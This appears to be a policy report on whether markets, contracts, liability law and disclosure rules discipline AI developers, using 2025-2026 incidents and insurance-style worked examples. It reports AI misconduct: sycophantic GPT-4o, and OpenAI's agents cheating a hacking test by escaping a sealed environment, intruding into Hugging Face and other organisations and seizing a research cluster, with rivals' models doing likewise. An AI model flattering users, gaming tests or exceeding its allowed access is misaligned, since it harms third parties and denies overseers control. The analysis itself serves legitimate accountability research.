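An agreement among AI developers to slow down may be illegal, because US antitrust law generally forbids competitors to agree to limit what they produce. *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) explains that the features that would make a pause work, such as firm commitments, checks on each other and penalties for cheating, also make it look like a cartel. Courts might not accept safety as a defense, since the Supreme Court rejected that argument from engineers who had banned competitive bidding. A law requiring developers to stop at certain danger levels would largely solve the problem. An antitrust exemption would be more controversial, and Fladgate reports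 that the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission is "deeply suspicious" of AI companies that ask for one.

Developers would also have to agree on what to limit. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested a cap based on pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text before further training. According to IT之家, Anthropic's Jared Kaplan replied that later training can make a model much more capable without changing its pretraining loss. The cap would have restricted OpenAI's GPT-4.5 before its more capable o3.

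In November 2026 METR found that Anthropic was developing AI about twice as fast as a year earlier. By thezvi's reading, Anthropic's share prospectus says that the company will lose to its rivals unless it can use AI to build better AI, and that it won't slow frontier development on its own.

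## How customers and investors responded to AI incidents in 2025 and 2026

AI developers had several public failures in 2025 and 2026. None was a catastrophe, but they differed in whom they harmed and how easily customers could see them, so they provide a rough test of market discipline on developers.

### Failures that users could see

On April 25, 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, and users soon noticed it had become excessively flattering. They posted examples of it praising terrible ideas, and OpenAI began to withdraw the update on April 28. No court or regulator had to intervene. Market discipline worked quickly because anyone could find the fault by chatting with the model for a few minutes.

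But customers had also helped cause the fault. OpenAI explained on May 2 that it had started training on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favor agreeable answers. Users who tried the new version before its release had seemed to like it, and OpenAI released it even though some of its expert testers had felt that something was slightly off.

ChatGPT's handling of suicidal users changed more slowly. Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, killed himself in April 2025 after months of conversations with ChatGPT in which he discussed suicide. His parents sued OpenAI on August 26. That day OpenAI acknowledged that its safeguards could weaken during long conversations, and on September 29 it introduced parental controls. The lawsuit may not have been the only cause, because the press covered the case heavily and the Federal Trade Commission opened an inquiry into chatbots and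 children in September. Customer losses explain little of the change, since ChatGPT's weekly users grew from about 700 million in August to 800 million in October.

Customers even pushed OpenAI in the opposite direction that August. OpenAI replaced GPT-4o, the model Raine had used, with GPT-5, which it had trained to flatter people less. So many users missed GPT-4o that OpenAI restored it for paying customers within days.

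### The Hugging Face intrusion

OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, while OpenAI was testing their hacking skills in what should have been a sealed environment. They were trying to cheat on the test by finding the answers elsewhere, and nobody had told them to attack Hugging Face. Tom's Guide's *AI agents are going rogue* reports that the test involved roughly 700 agents.

In its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) of July 16, Hugging Face reported that the intruder had reached some internal datasets and credentials. Hugging Face said it had found no tampering with the public models it hosts. OpenAI connected the attack to its own models on July 20 and announced this the next day. Over the next two months, three of OpenAI's rivals disclosed intrusions by their own models, according to the Associated Press' *A Timeline of Developments in AI Safety* (2026).

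| Developer | Date of disclosure | Organizations entered | What came before the disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|
| **OpenAI** | July 21 | Hugging Face, with others coming to light later | Hugging Face had reported the attack five days earlier |
| **Anthropic** | July 30 | Three | Anthropic had reviewed 141,006 test runs because of OpenAI's disclosure |
| **Meta** | August 5 | One | The Information had reported the incident |
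| **Google** | September 18 | Three | The Wall Street Journal had asked about the incidents |

By late September, OpenAI had notified more than 100 organizations that its models might have affected them. *Report reveals yet more cases of OpenAI's 'rogue AI' agents hacking websites* (Nolan, 2026) describes a June intrusion into an Australian government agency, which OpenAI did not report to the government until September 10. Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, found more victims and signs that the activity had begun by March and continued into mid-September, after OpenAI had introduced stricter controls.

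Customers heard about several of these intrusions only because a victim, a newspaper or a nonprofit made them public. According to the blogger Simon Willison, Google had known about its incidents since July but didn't think they warranted disclosure. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that neither of the two victims the company had managed to reach had noticed its models' activity.

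### What business customers did

The best public evidence on customers comes from Ramp, which provides payment cards and expense software to US businesses. Each month it reports what share of those businesses pay each AI developer. The figures below come from Ramp's *Cracks in the AI thesis*, its later update on September and *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1* (2026). Those marked "about" were calculated by subtracting the monthly changes Ramp reported.

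| Month in 2026 | Paid OpenAI | Paid Anthropic | Paid any AI developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| **July** | 39.7% | 43.5% | about 54.9% |
| **August** | about 39.5% | about 43.5% | about 55.3% |
| **September** | 40.6% | 43.8% | 55.9% |
| **October** | 40.6% | 44.8% | 56.8% |

OpenAI disclosed the intrusion near the end of July. Its share rose by 0.23 percentage points that month, fell by about 0.2 points in August, the first full month after the disclosure, and rose by 1.12 points in September. If the Hugging Face attack caused the whole August decline, it drove away about one in 180 of OpenAI's paying businesses for a month.

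OpenAI's revenue was running at about $50 billion a year by the end of September, according to a Financial Times report cited in *OpenAI reportedly raises $11B in new funding at $1.25T valuation* (Deutscher, 2026). About half comes from businesses. If the missing customers were of average size, losing them for a month would have cost OpenAI about $12 million. The loss would be about twice as large if OpenAI would otherwise have grown as fast as it did in July.

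These figures can't show that the attack had no effect. Ramp's customers aren't a random sample of US businesses and probably lean toward technology firms. The August dip is also so small that rounding or a data revision could explain much of it. More importantly, the index counts businesses, not their spending, and 1% of them provide 80% of the revenue that OpenAI and Anthropic receive from the group. A few large customers could have cut their spending sharply without moving the index.

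Semafor's *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model* (2026) reports that OpenAI released its new flagship on September 3, initially only to businesses. The release alone could explain OpenAI's rise that month. AI prices were also falling. Without these changes, the news from Australia and elsewhere might have hurt OpenAI in September. OpenAI's flat October could be a delayed reaction to that news, but SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's AI company, gained 2.2 points that month and may have taken some of the growth OpenAI would otherwise have had.

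Anthropic is not a good comparison either, because it disclosed its own intrusions nine days after OpenAI did. Customers who wanted a developer without such incidents therefore had few alternatives.

Unhappy customers could easily have left. Ramp reports that many businesses already pay several developers, that switching between models is getting easier, and that contracts with OpenAI and Anthropic are not very restrictive. CrowdStrike's customers may have stayed because replacing their security software was expensive, but that explanation is much weaker for OpenAI's customers.

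More likely, customers stayed because they didn't feel threatened. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) says that the attack affected neither customer data nor its products. OpenAI also found that a model's tendency to break into systems could fall more than 100-fold under the settings used in ChatGPT. A customer who believed this had good reason to stay, even if the tests were dangerous to everyone else. This fits what the studies of pollution and UK financial misconduct found when the victims were outsiders.

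Business partners didn't punish OpenAI much either. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, praised OpenAI's help with the investigation, according to *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (Axios, 2026). Other AI companies were more worried about the government's reaction. *The OpenAI Hack Is Fueling a New Fight Over Open-Source AI* (Perrigo, 2026) reports that within a week many of them, along with OpenAI, had signed a letter urging the US government not to ban models that anyone can download.

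### Why OpenAI slowed down anyway

OpenAI nevertheless became more careful. It paused part of its training for two weeks, moved staff to security and safety work, and in late August was still holding back its largest planned training run of that kind. It acknowledged a "significant cost" and delays to its research. On September 28 it also shelved a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra, after alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend. The Associated Press reports that the model was much better at completing tasks but had shown unauthorized behavior, and that OpenAI researchers had raised concerns.

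A few million dollars of lost business can't explain such expensive decisions. If market discipline caused them, it did so through fear of how customers or investors might react to a worse incident.

OpenAI had several other reasons to be careful. Australia's prime minister had publicly criticized it four days before it shelved the model, and it had just disclosed its agents' activity on US government websites. It needed to keep the trust of governments that could restrict its products, and to retain the researchers who were worried about the model. It also planned to sell shares to the public in 2027, when a new scandal could be very costly.

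OpenAI also had reason to fear for its own systems, because in July the agents had taken full control of one of its research computing clusters as well as breaking into Hugging Face. A model that ignores its limits can damage the developer's own research, so the developer bears some of the harm and has a private incentive to fix the fault. It wouldn't have that incentive to fix a model that helps a criminal attack somebody else.

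Shelving GPT-6.1 Astra probably also cost OpenAI less than it seems, because the company could keep selling GPT-6 Astra while it worked on the next model. OpenAI had released GPT-6 Astra less than four weeks earlier, and Deutscher still described it as the company's most capable general-purpose model in early November.

The order of events doesn't show which motive mattered most. In late May, an OpenAI team noticed agents communicating and reaching the internet without permission, but the pauses came only after the Hugging Face attack. That timing is consistent with OpenAI acting only once the public was watching. It is also consistent with OpenAI's statement that the leaders who handled an early July security incident didn't understand how serious the agents' behavior was, and the attack itself would have alarmed them even if it had stayed secret.

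Anthropic's response is slightly better evidence that a developer will take care without public pressure. On July 23 it found transcripts suggesting that its models might have reached the internet, and it stopped all its hacking tests that day, a week before it told the public. But it had started looking only because of OpenAI's disclosure, and it may have expected its own incidents to become public eventually. It was also less willing than OpenAI to slow down in general. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that in August, days before OpenAI announced its pause, Anthropic insisted that its safety measures were good enough for it to continue.

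### When customers object to a precaution

Customers can also punish a developer for being careful. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it began keeping customers' prompts and the model's answers for at least 30 days. Many business customers had previously used Claude with zero data retention, meaning Anthropic stored neither.

Anthropic imposed the retention rule itself. *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* explains that a sophisticated attacker can spread an attack over many conversations and accounts, each of which looks harmless. Anthropic can detect the pattern only if it keeps the conversations long enough to compare them. The rule partly protected customers, since some attackers use stolen customer accounts, but it also protected strangers whom attackers might target.

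Customers quickly objected to Anthropic's data retention requirement. The day after the release, Reuters relayed a report that Microsoft was limiting its employees' use of Fable 5 while its lawyers studied the requirement. Banks, hospitals and law firms had particular trouble because they often can't let another company store confidential records (Willing, 2026, *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1*). But Anthropic's June notice quoted the security chiefs of two customers, Stripe and Databricks, in support of its safeguards.

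Anthropic's competitor OpenAI added to the pressure on August 19, when it announced a way to look for misuse without retaining customers' data. The next day, news broke that Anthropic planned to change its data retention rule. CNA's *Anthropic plans to change enterprise data retention policy, source says* reported that the company had been working on the change with customers for months, so OpenAI's announcement may have affected the timing but can't have prompted the work.

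The records are still kept under Anthropic's new data retention policy, but business customers can store them in their own cloud accounts. *Anthropic softens its data retention policy for Mythos and Fable model use* (Bonifacic, 2026) reported this option in late November. Anthropic's software scans the records for signs of misuse and alerts the customer, whose staff decide what to do. Anthropic's share prospectus had listed its stance on retention as a business risk.

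Market discipline partly succeeded here, because customers forced Anthropic to find a less burdensome way to get much of the same protection, as a good regulator would want. But the new system has weaknesses that matter more to outsiders than to customers. Anthropic employees no longer review the alerts, so if the attacker works for the customer, the alert may go to the attacker's colleagues or to the attacker. Under Anthropic's *Covered Models*, eligible customers can have zero retention until they can move to the new system. During that time, Anthropic can still block individual dangerous requests but will find it harder to spot an attack spread over many of them.

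It isn't clear how many sales Anthropic lost because of the rule. In its first month, Fable 5 accounted for 11.4% of what businesses in a Ramp sample spent on Anthropic's models, while OpenAI's flagship accounted for 23% of spending on OpenAI's models. Ramp attributes Fable 5's low share to its price, since it cost about twice as much to use. Customers who disliked the rule could also keep using older Claude models, to which it didn't apply. Anthropic's share of paying businesses rose by 1.1 percentage points in July, so customers were avoiding Fable 5 rather than leaving Anthropic.

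Like sales lost to a delay, sales lost this way add to the cost of a precaution, so a developer may reject a worthwhile safeguard even if it costs almost nothing to run.

### What investors did

Investors valued OpenAI much more highly after the attack than before it. In March 2026 they valued the company at $852 billion. By September they were discussing $1.2 trillion or more, according to The Information's *OpenAI's Next Round*, and in November OpenAI raised $11 billion at a valuation of $1.25 trillion.

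In between, current and former staff sold about $7 billion of shares at the old valuation of $852 billion, as Walter (2026) reports in *OpenAI-Aktie*. OpenAI bought the shares itself at a price tied to the March round, so the sale is not evidence of how outside investors had reacted to the attack.

OpenAI's November valuation might have been higher without the incidents. *OpenAI Just Raised $11 Billion at a $1.25 Trillion Valuation* (Ehsan, 2026) cites press reports that the company had first sought $1.4 trillion, though its chief financial officer disputed this. If the reports are right, the valuation was 11% below the original target. The value that some investors put on Anthropic fell by about a quarter, from roughly $2 trillion to $1.5 trillion. If investors had been punishing OpenAI in particular, its shortfall would probably have been larger than Anthropic's decline. The comparison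 is rough because it uses hoped-for valuations instead of market prices, and the incidents could have hurt both companies.

Business news is a simpler explanation for both changes. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said its growth had picked up after it launched a new model in June. AI shares fell in October after a report that OpenAI's revenue was much lower than people had believed. Investors care about revenue, and the incidents had done little to reduce it.

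An event study of the summer's incidents can't use Anthropic's share price, because the company did not go public until November 19. The shares have also moved too much since then for anyone to detect a modest reaction to safety news. They rose 17% on their first day, but four days later they traded at about $86, only slightly above the $83 offer price. By December 4 they were about 45% above the offer price, according to Fortune.

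Morningstar's *Anthropic's IPO will be huge—and risky* told investors to look for serious safety incidents in Anthropic's filing, because a failure could bring lawsuits, regulation and a loss of customers' trust. It also told them to watch whether stronger safeguards might delay products or limit what Anthropic could earn from its best models. An investor following this advice could mark a developer down for its precautions as well as for its accidents.

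In the running example, if a disaster would cost the developer only $40 billion, skipping the safety measure raises its expected profit by $800 million a year. At an interest rate of 5%, that extra profit is worth about $16 billion today, or 0.9% of Anthropic's value at the end of its first day of trading. Perfectly informed investors would therefore push the share price up slightly on learning that the developer had skipped a measure society badly needed.

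The result reverses if investors expect a disaster to destroy the whole company. The measure would then be worth $8.75 billion a year to Anthropic's shareholders, and news that the company had skipped it should lower the share price by about 9%. Investors can therefore discipline a developer through its share price, but only if they learn whether it took the measure and expect to bear most of the cost of a disaster.

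### Disasters that share prices can't register

Even well-informed investors have trouble pricing a disaster that would ruin everything else they could own. An investor who thinks Anthropic is reckless can sell its shares, which pushes the price down, and buy something safer. But selling offers no protection if the disaster would destroy the safer investment too.

Event studies would miss such a risk too. Suppose news makes investors fear a catastrophe that would halve the value of every company. If all shares fall by 3%, a developer whose shares normally move in line with the market has an abnormal return of zero. The study would therefore show no effect on the developer, even though investors had learned of a grave threat to every company.

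Traders can't easily correct the developer's share price by betting against it, either. A short seller borrows shares, sells them and hopes to buy them back for less later. Until a catastrophe happens, the short seller loses money whenever the shares rise. After a severe enough catastrophe, the stock exchange might be closed and the short seller's broker bankrupt, leaving the short seller unable to collect any profit. Few people will therefore spend much effort researching the danger.

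This problem matters mainly for catastrophes far larger than a $400 billion disaster, such as an AI system escaping human control and causing damage worldwide. A $400 billion loss is about a tenth of what Microsoft alone was worth in early November, and most of an investor's other assets would survive it. But investors could think a worldwide catastrophe quite likely and still pay $1.25 trillion for OpenAI, because they would be paying for the profits they expect if it doesn't happen.

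## Contract terms that limit or fix liability for rare losses

AI developers sell their models under contracts that limit what a customer can claim if something goes wrong. Such a limit can suit both sides if both understand the risk, because they can leave the loss with whoever can prevent it more cheaply and adjust the price. Suppose a business has a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of losing $50 million because a model fails, an average loss of $5,000 a year. The developer can halve that risk for $500 a year, while the business would have to spend $4,000. If the developer accepts the loss and charges $4,000 a year more, each side gains $1,000 a year.

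Many people treat a 1 in 10,000 chance as zero. A customer who does this sees no benefit in paying more for a seller to accept liability, so they buy from a cheaper rival that leaves them with the loss, even though they can do little to prevent it.

### Terms that buyers don't notice

Korobkin (2003), in *Bounded Rationality, Standard Form Contracts, and Unconscionability*, argues that sellers have a reason to favor themselves in any contract term that buyers don't notice, whether or not the term makes the two sides better off overall. Buyers compare only a few features of a product, such as its price, so sellers compete on those. A seller that improves an unnoticed term pays for the improvement and gains no customers from it.

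Korobkin accepts that a one-sided term, such as a limit on liability, may be sensible if the customer can bear the loss more easily than the seller. But the term's survival in a competitive market is no evidence that it is sensible. Korobkin recommends more mandatory terms and a revised version of unconscionability, the doctrine that lets courts refuse to enforce grossly unfair terms. Part of this idea reached the American Law Institute's restatement of consumer contract law. McCoy (2025) describes early versions of the restatement that would have let courts apply unconscionability to terms that don't affect many consumers' decisions, even if the seller had given proper notice of them.

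In 1979, Alan Schwartz and Louis Wilde developed the opposing argument that a minority of careful buyers can protect everyone else. Sellers usually can't tell careful buyers from careless ones, so they offer everyone the same contract. Suppose a seller makes a profit of $20 per customer and could save $1 per customer by worsening a term. Its total profit would fall if more than 1 customer in 21 left as a result.

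Bakos, Marotta-Wurgler and Trossen (2014), in *Does Anyone Read the Fine Print?*, tested whether enough shoppers read contract terms to discourage sellers from offering bad ones. They tracked 48,154 monthly visitors to the websites of 90 online software companies. Only one or two of every 1,000 shoppers opened the license agreement, and most of those read little of it. Even if two in 1,000 had read a bad term and left, a seller would still have gained by worsening it unless its profit per customer was at least about 500 times the saving per customer. Because comparing sellers online is easy, Bakos and colleagues conclude that the effort of reading and understanding the terms is the main deterrent to shoppers.

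In an interview for NYU Law's *Focusing on the Fine Print*, Marotta-Wurgler described another test of more than 500 software contracts. Terms that buyers could see only after paying were no worse than terms they could read beforehand. If careful readers had been disciplining sellers, one would expect the terms available before purchase to be better.

Both studies looked at software, which is close to what AI developers sell, but the behavior of retail shoppers is weak evidence of how a bank that pays lawyers to read its contracts would behave. Journalists and consumer groups can also warn people who never open a license. The evidence against relying on a careful minority of readers is therefore strong for individual users and much weaker for large businesses.

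In *The No-Reading Problem* (2014), Schwartz and Ian Ayres later proposed that sellers could enforce a term that was worse than buyers expected only if they displayed it in a standard warning box. A box could tell a customer that the developer will pay at most $100, but the customer would still have to judge how likely a larger loss was.

### What AI developers' contracts provide

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all cap the damages they will pay. The caps for individuals are in OpenAI's *Terms of Use* (2026) and Anthropic's *Consumer Terms of Service* (2025). Those for businesses are in Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* and the services agreement OpenAI used from May 2025. ConductAtlas, a service that tracks companies' terms, reports in *Exceptions to aggregate liability cap* that OpenAI has since issued a new version of that agreement with the same exceptions to the cap. ConductAtlas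 also quotes Google's general cap, and SaaSGuard's *Risk Report* (2026) quotes Google Cloud's.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Most an individual can claim** | 12 months' fees or $100, whichever is greater | Six months' fees or $100, whichever is greater | Fees paid or $200, whichever is greater |
| **Most a business can usually claim** | 12 months' fees | 12 months' fees | 12 months' fees (Google Cloud) |

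These are standard terms, and large customers may negotiate better ones in private. Customers have less protection when they use beta services, which are the least tested products. Under Anthropic's *Service Specific Terms*, a business can claim at most $1,000 over a beta service, and OpenAI's 2025 agreement excluded all liability for beta services.

OpenAI's and Anthropic's business terms also generally exclude liability for indirect losses, including lost profits, which are often the largest part of what a business loses when its systems stop. Anthropic applies its limits to claims for negligence and strict product liability as well as breach of contract. OpenAI's 2025 agreement lifted its limits for gross negligence and willful misconduct. Anthropic's terms contain no such exception, but California law, which governs its contracts with US customers, doesn't let a company limit its liability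 for injuries it causes willfully.

Both developers offer business customers an indemnity, a promise to cover their legal bills, against claims that a model's output infringes copyright. The indemnity has various exceptions, but the cap doesn't apply to it. This fits Korobkin's theory that sellers improve the terms buyers notice, since copyright was a well-publicized danger that worried many business customers. It isn't conclusive, because developers also choose the training data and may simply be able to bear copyright risk at lower cost.

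Customers indemnify developers in return. OpenAI's 2025 agreement required business customers to cover outsiders' claims related to their content or to applications they had built on OpenAI's models. Anthropic requires business customers to cover claims related to their inputs or to uses that break Anthropic's rules, except to the extent that a claim arises from Anthropic's own misconduct. Because the caps don't apply to these indemnities either, a small software company could owe a developer far more for an outsider's injury than the developer would owe for the software company's losses.

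The terms also make customers responsible for autonomous agents, which act on their behalf with little supervision. OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026), updated in November, make users responsible for what their agents do, including any payments the agents make. Anthropic makes individual users responsible for all of Claude's actions and warns that those actions may not work as the user intended. Google's *Gemini Enterprise* terms make business customers "solely responsible" for supervising agents and for everything the agents do.

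Customers can prevent some of these accidents by not giving an agent access to their bank accounts or most important databases, but only the developer can retrain a model that ignores its instructions. The terms make customers bear the losses from both kinds of accident.

### A large loss under a typical cap

Suppose a delivery company pays a developer $2 million a year for a coding agent. The agent introduces a bug into the company's routing software that stops deliveries for three days. The company spends $10 million on repairs and loses $70 million in profits.

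The contract excludes the lost profits and caps other damages at $2 million. Even if the company proves that the developer was negligent, it recovers at most $2 million of its $80 million loss. It must bear the rest itself unless it has insurance that doesn't exclude AI failures.

If the chance of such a failure is 1 in 1,000 a year, the company's average loss is $80,000 a year, of which the developer pays at most $2,000. Suppose better testing would halve the risk at a cost of $10,000 a year for this customer. The testing would reduce the two sides' combined average loss by $40,000 a year but save the developer only $1,000 in damages. The developer may still do the testing to avoid losing the customer, though that depends on the customer noticing the difference before an accident.

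A well-informed customer could offer to pay $10,000 more for the testing, but might not be able to check that the developer had done it. A higher liability cap would make the developer's promise to test more believable, because a developer that accepted liability for the full $80 million would save $40,000 a year by testing.

For an individual, the liability cap can be just as small relative to the loss. If an agent sends $15,000 to the wrong account, a user who pays $20 a month could claim at most $240 from OpenAI or $120 from Anthropic under their standard terms.

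### People outside the contract

A liability cap in a contract between a developer and its customer doesn't bind third parties, because they never agreed to it. Someone injured by an AI-controlled truck can sue the developer for the full harm, subject to the gaps in tort law. Weil and Arnold (2025), in *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group*, would give developers and their customers wide freedom to divide liability between themselves, except for harm to third parties.

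In a contract between an AI developer and a delivery company, neither side represents the pedestrians who might be injured. If both companies expect to escape paying for those injuries, they both gain from a cheaper and more dangerous product. Better information about the danger wouldn't help, because the loss would fall on somebody else. The developer can't negotiate with the pedestrians directly, either, because nobody knows in advance which of millions of people will be hurt, and each would prefer that somebody else pay for the precaution.

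Indemnities can still affect outsiders indirectly, because a developer that can pass a victim's claim on to a customer has less reason to prevent the injury. This effect is limited when the harm is enormous and the customer is small, because the customer will run out of money and the developer will have to pay the rest. A large customer could pay much more of the claim.

Voiding the caps in customers' contracts would therefore close only part of the gap in the running example. Suppose $100 billion of the $400 billion in harm falls on business customers, who paid the developer $10 billion in the past year. The caps limit their recovery to $10 billion, which is already counted in the developer's $40 billion loss. If the law voided the caps and the exclusions, and these customers could prove their full losses, the developer's loss would rise to $130 billion. The safety measure would then be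 worth $650 million a year to the developer instead of $200 million, but it costs $1 billion. The developer would adopt it only if it also had to pay for much of the harm to outsiders.

### The EU's Product Liability Directive

The EU already has a liability rule that contracts can't remove, and it will soon cover software explicitly. The revised Product Liability Directive (2024/2853) applies to products that reach the market after December 9, 2026, which is also the deadline for member states to write it into national law. Older products stay under the 1985 directive, which left it unclear whether software counted as a product.

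The new directive treats software as a product, including AI systems that people use over the internet. Liability is strict, but the victim has to prove that the product was less safe than people are entitled to expect and that this defect caused the harm. Courts can order the manufacturer to hand over evidence. If technical complexity makes the case excessively difficult to prove, a court can presume a defect or a causal link that the victim has shown to be likely.

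The directive covers death, physical injury, medically recognized psychological harm, and damage to private property and data. Any individual who suffers one of these losses can claim, including a bystander who never used the product. No contract can limit the manufacturer's liability to the victim. The manufacturer also can't reduce its liability because a third party contributed to the harm, which should help victims when a criminal exploits a defect.

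The 1985 directive let member states cap a manufacturer's total liability for deaths and injuries from identical products with the same defect, and Germany set its cap at €85 million. The new directive removes that option, which matters especially for catastrophes.

But companies can't claim under the directive, and it excludes property and data that people use only for work. It also doesn't cover financial loss without injury or damage. The delivery company would recover none of its $80 million, and shops that lost a week's sales because an AI system had shut down payment networks would recover nothing either. The European Commission withdrew a separate proposal on AI liability in 2025, so these victims have to rely on national law and their contracts.

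Two defenses could also protect developers in the cases that worry people most. A manufacturer isn't liable if no one could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time, though member states can remove this defense. That could excuse a developer whose model failed in a new way. A manufacturer also isn't liable for a product it never put on the market or into service. A model that escaped during internal testing, like the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face, would probably fall outside the directive even if it hurt many people.

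### The Future of Life Institute's model bill

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns for tighter control of advanced AI, published a model bill for US states in July 2026. It has no force unless a state passes it. Future of Life Institute's *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act* covers only disasters that meet at least one of these conditions:

- at least 100 deaths
- substantial injury or illness to at least 500 people
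- significant disruption of critical infrastructure
- more than $1 billion in property damage

Deaths and injuries can come from one event or build up over 12 months across a developer's models. Property damage also counts over 12 months.

The bill classifies frontier AI development as an abnormally dangerous activity, like blasting with explosives. Victims have to show that the model caused the catastrophe, but not that the developer was careless or the model defective. In the running example, they would not have to prove that the missing safety measure would have prevented the catastrophe. If the developer had to pay for all the harm and could afford to, it would adopt the measure.

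Unlike the EU directive, the bill covers development and training as well as release, so it would apply to a model that escaped during testing. A developer that publishes its model's weights, the numbers that allow anyone to run it, would be liable for reasonably foreseeable catastrophes for five years. If several frontier developers contributed to a model, victims could recover the full amount from any one of them.

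The bill would override any contract that limits a victim's remedies or sends the claim to arbitration. It would also void any customer's promise to cover a frontier developer's liability under the bill. Customers, cloud providers and universities would be liable under it only if they were frontier developers or closely tied to one. The Future of Life Institute's *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026) argues that developers push liability onto smaller firms that can't test or fix the underlying model. OpenAI's and Anthropic's indemnities partly support this complaint.

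The bill would apply to developers that have carried out at least one training run of more than 10^26 operations. It would also cover those developers' smaller models if they were general-purpose and capable of causing a catastrophe, although the institute's summary describes the bill as covering only models trained above the threshold. Covering smaller models avoids a gap in California's SB 53, which requires no risk assessments for models below the threshold.

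The bill is less clear about which losses victims could recover. A week without payment networks would surely count as disruption of critical infrastructure, but the bill doesn't specify whether a shop could claim its lost sales. A court might apply the usual rule against claims for purely financial loss. The bill also doesn't change contracts below its thresholds, so the delivery company's cap would still apply unless its loss was part of a much larger disaster. And it doesn't require developers to hold enough money or insurance to pay.

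### Objections to liability that contracts can't remove

Customers would first notice higher prices. With the safety measure, the developer in the running example would spend $1 billion a year on safety and expect to pay an average of $2 billion a year in damages. If its revenue was $50 billion, it would have to charge about 6% more to cover both. When the harm falls on outsiders, the higher price is a reason to impose liability, since customers would otherwise enjoy low prices at the outsiders' expense. When the losses are customers' own, the higher price buys them protection, which they may or may not want.

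Lawsuits also cost money, as Polinsky and Shavell emphasize. That objection is strongest for frequent, minor losses, where courts might have to sort through thousands of doubtful claims. Weil and Arnold argue that excessive litigation is least worrying when the event that triggers liability is clear and rare. The institute's bill would lead to few lawsuits until a catastrophe occurred, but the litigation could then last for decades.

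Liability might also lead developers to withdraw useful products. In the 1980s, lawsuits drove several manufacturers out of the US market for childhood vaccines, and Congress set up a compensation scheme to keep the rest in business. Withdrawing a model is desirable if its expected harm exceeds its expected benefit. But a developer that pays for all the harm and collects only part of the benefit may also withdraw a model that does more good than harm. For example, a model that speeds up medical research could save people who never pay the developer. This is a valid objection, although a government could subsidize such research without excusing the developer from liability.

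The case for letting the parties choose their own liability terms is strongest for large businesses. A bank knows what an hour without its computers would cost and can keep a backup system. Its shareholders can also spread their money across many companies, so an $80 million loss may hardly affect them. The bank might sensibly accept a cap on the developer's liability in return for a lower price. If the developer had to cover the whole loss, the bank would have less reason to maintain the backup.

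That is a good reason not to void every cap. The EU directive avoids the problem by leaving out companies' losses, but the institute's bill would override even a cap that a bank had negotiated with full knowledge of the risk. A legislature could fix this by letting large businesses waive claims for their own financial losses while keeping the ban on waivers for everyone else. The bank would still have to consider that a failure in a widely used model could harm its suppliers, customers and insurer on the same day.

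## Compulsory disclosure of tail risks

A bank can negotiate a sensible liability cap only if it knows how likely the loss is, and the developer usually knows more about that than the bank does. Whether the developer will voluntarily disclose what it knows depends largely on what customers conclude when it stays silent.

### When firms disclose voluntarily

Three hypothetical developers have yearly chances of causing a disaster of 0.5%, 1% and 1.5%. Each knows its own figure and can prove it, and customers prefer less risk. If all three keep quiet, customers assume the average, 1%, so the safest developer gains by publishing its 0.5%. Customers then know that the other two average 1.25%, which gives the second developer a reason to publish its 1%. Only the riskiest developer stays silent, and customers can work out that its figure is 1.5%.

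Grossman's *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (1981) and Milgrom's *Good News and Bad News* (1981) prove versions of this result. In their models, the law has to punish lying but doesn't have to require disclosure.

Real buyers are less suspicious, even of ordinary products. Mathios (2000), in *The Impact of Mandatory Disclosure Laws on Product Choices*, studied US salad dressings before and after nutrition labels became compulsory. Most low-fat dressings already had labels, but most fattier ones didn't, and the unlabelled dressings varied widely in fat content. The fattiest lost sales once they had to carry a label, so some buyers had evidently not taken a missing label as a sign of high fat content.

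The models fit tail risks much worse than they fit salad dressing. Customers know that a manufacturer can measure the fat in its product, but they don't know whether a developer has estimated its chance of causing a disaster. Suppose half of all developers have a 0.5% risk and half have a 1% risk, and customers think only one developer in five has found out which risk it has. If a developer that finds out it has the 1% risk says nothing, customers can't distinguish it from one that never made an estimate. Its silence raises their estimate of its risk only from 0.75% to 0.78%.

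A developer also can't easily prove a claim about a rare disaster. An investor would need to see centuries of operation without a disaster to tell a 0.5% risk from a 1% risk, so a careful developer gains little by publishing an honest figure that a careless rival can copy. The threat of punishment for lying is also weak, because a false figure is just as hard to disprove.

Even when a developer discloses a risk, the people who read the disclosure may not be the people in danger. Someone who eats salad dressing cares how much fat is in it, but a business that buys a coding agent may not care much about a risk that falls mainly on strangers. OpenAI's customers mostly stayed after its agents broke into Hugging Face.

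Some developers publish bad news that no law requires them to publish. Anthropic's August 2026 risk report disclosed an eleven-month gap, which the company had failed to notice earlier, in one of the classifiers that screen for dangerous uses (ai.rud.is, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*, 2026). In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the blogger thezvi admits having been wrong to doubt the value of these reports, because Anthropic revealed a lot of new information, some of it alarming, that it could have withheld. This favorable view assumes that Anthropic didn't leave out the worst information, which readers can't check.

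### How a duty to disclose can backfire

Polinsky and Shavell (2012), in *Mandatory versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks*, warn that compulsory disclosure may lead firms to learn less about their own products, since they would have to publish whatever they found. Buyers do benefit when firms must reveal what they already know.

Suppose a $50 million study would show a developer whether its risk is 0.5% or 1%, and both results are equally likely. Publishing the good result would add $300 million to its profit, and publishing the bad one would subtract $300 million. If the developer must publish either result, the possible gain and loss cancel out on average, so it loses the $50 million spent on the study. If it can hide bad news without arousing suspicion, it gains an average of $100 million after paying for the study. The developer therefore has a financial reason to run the study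 only if disclosure is voluntary.

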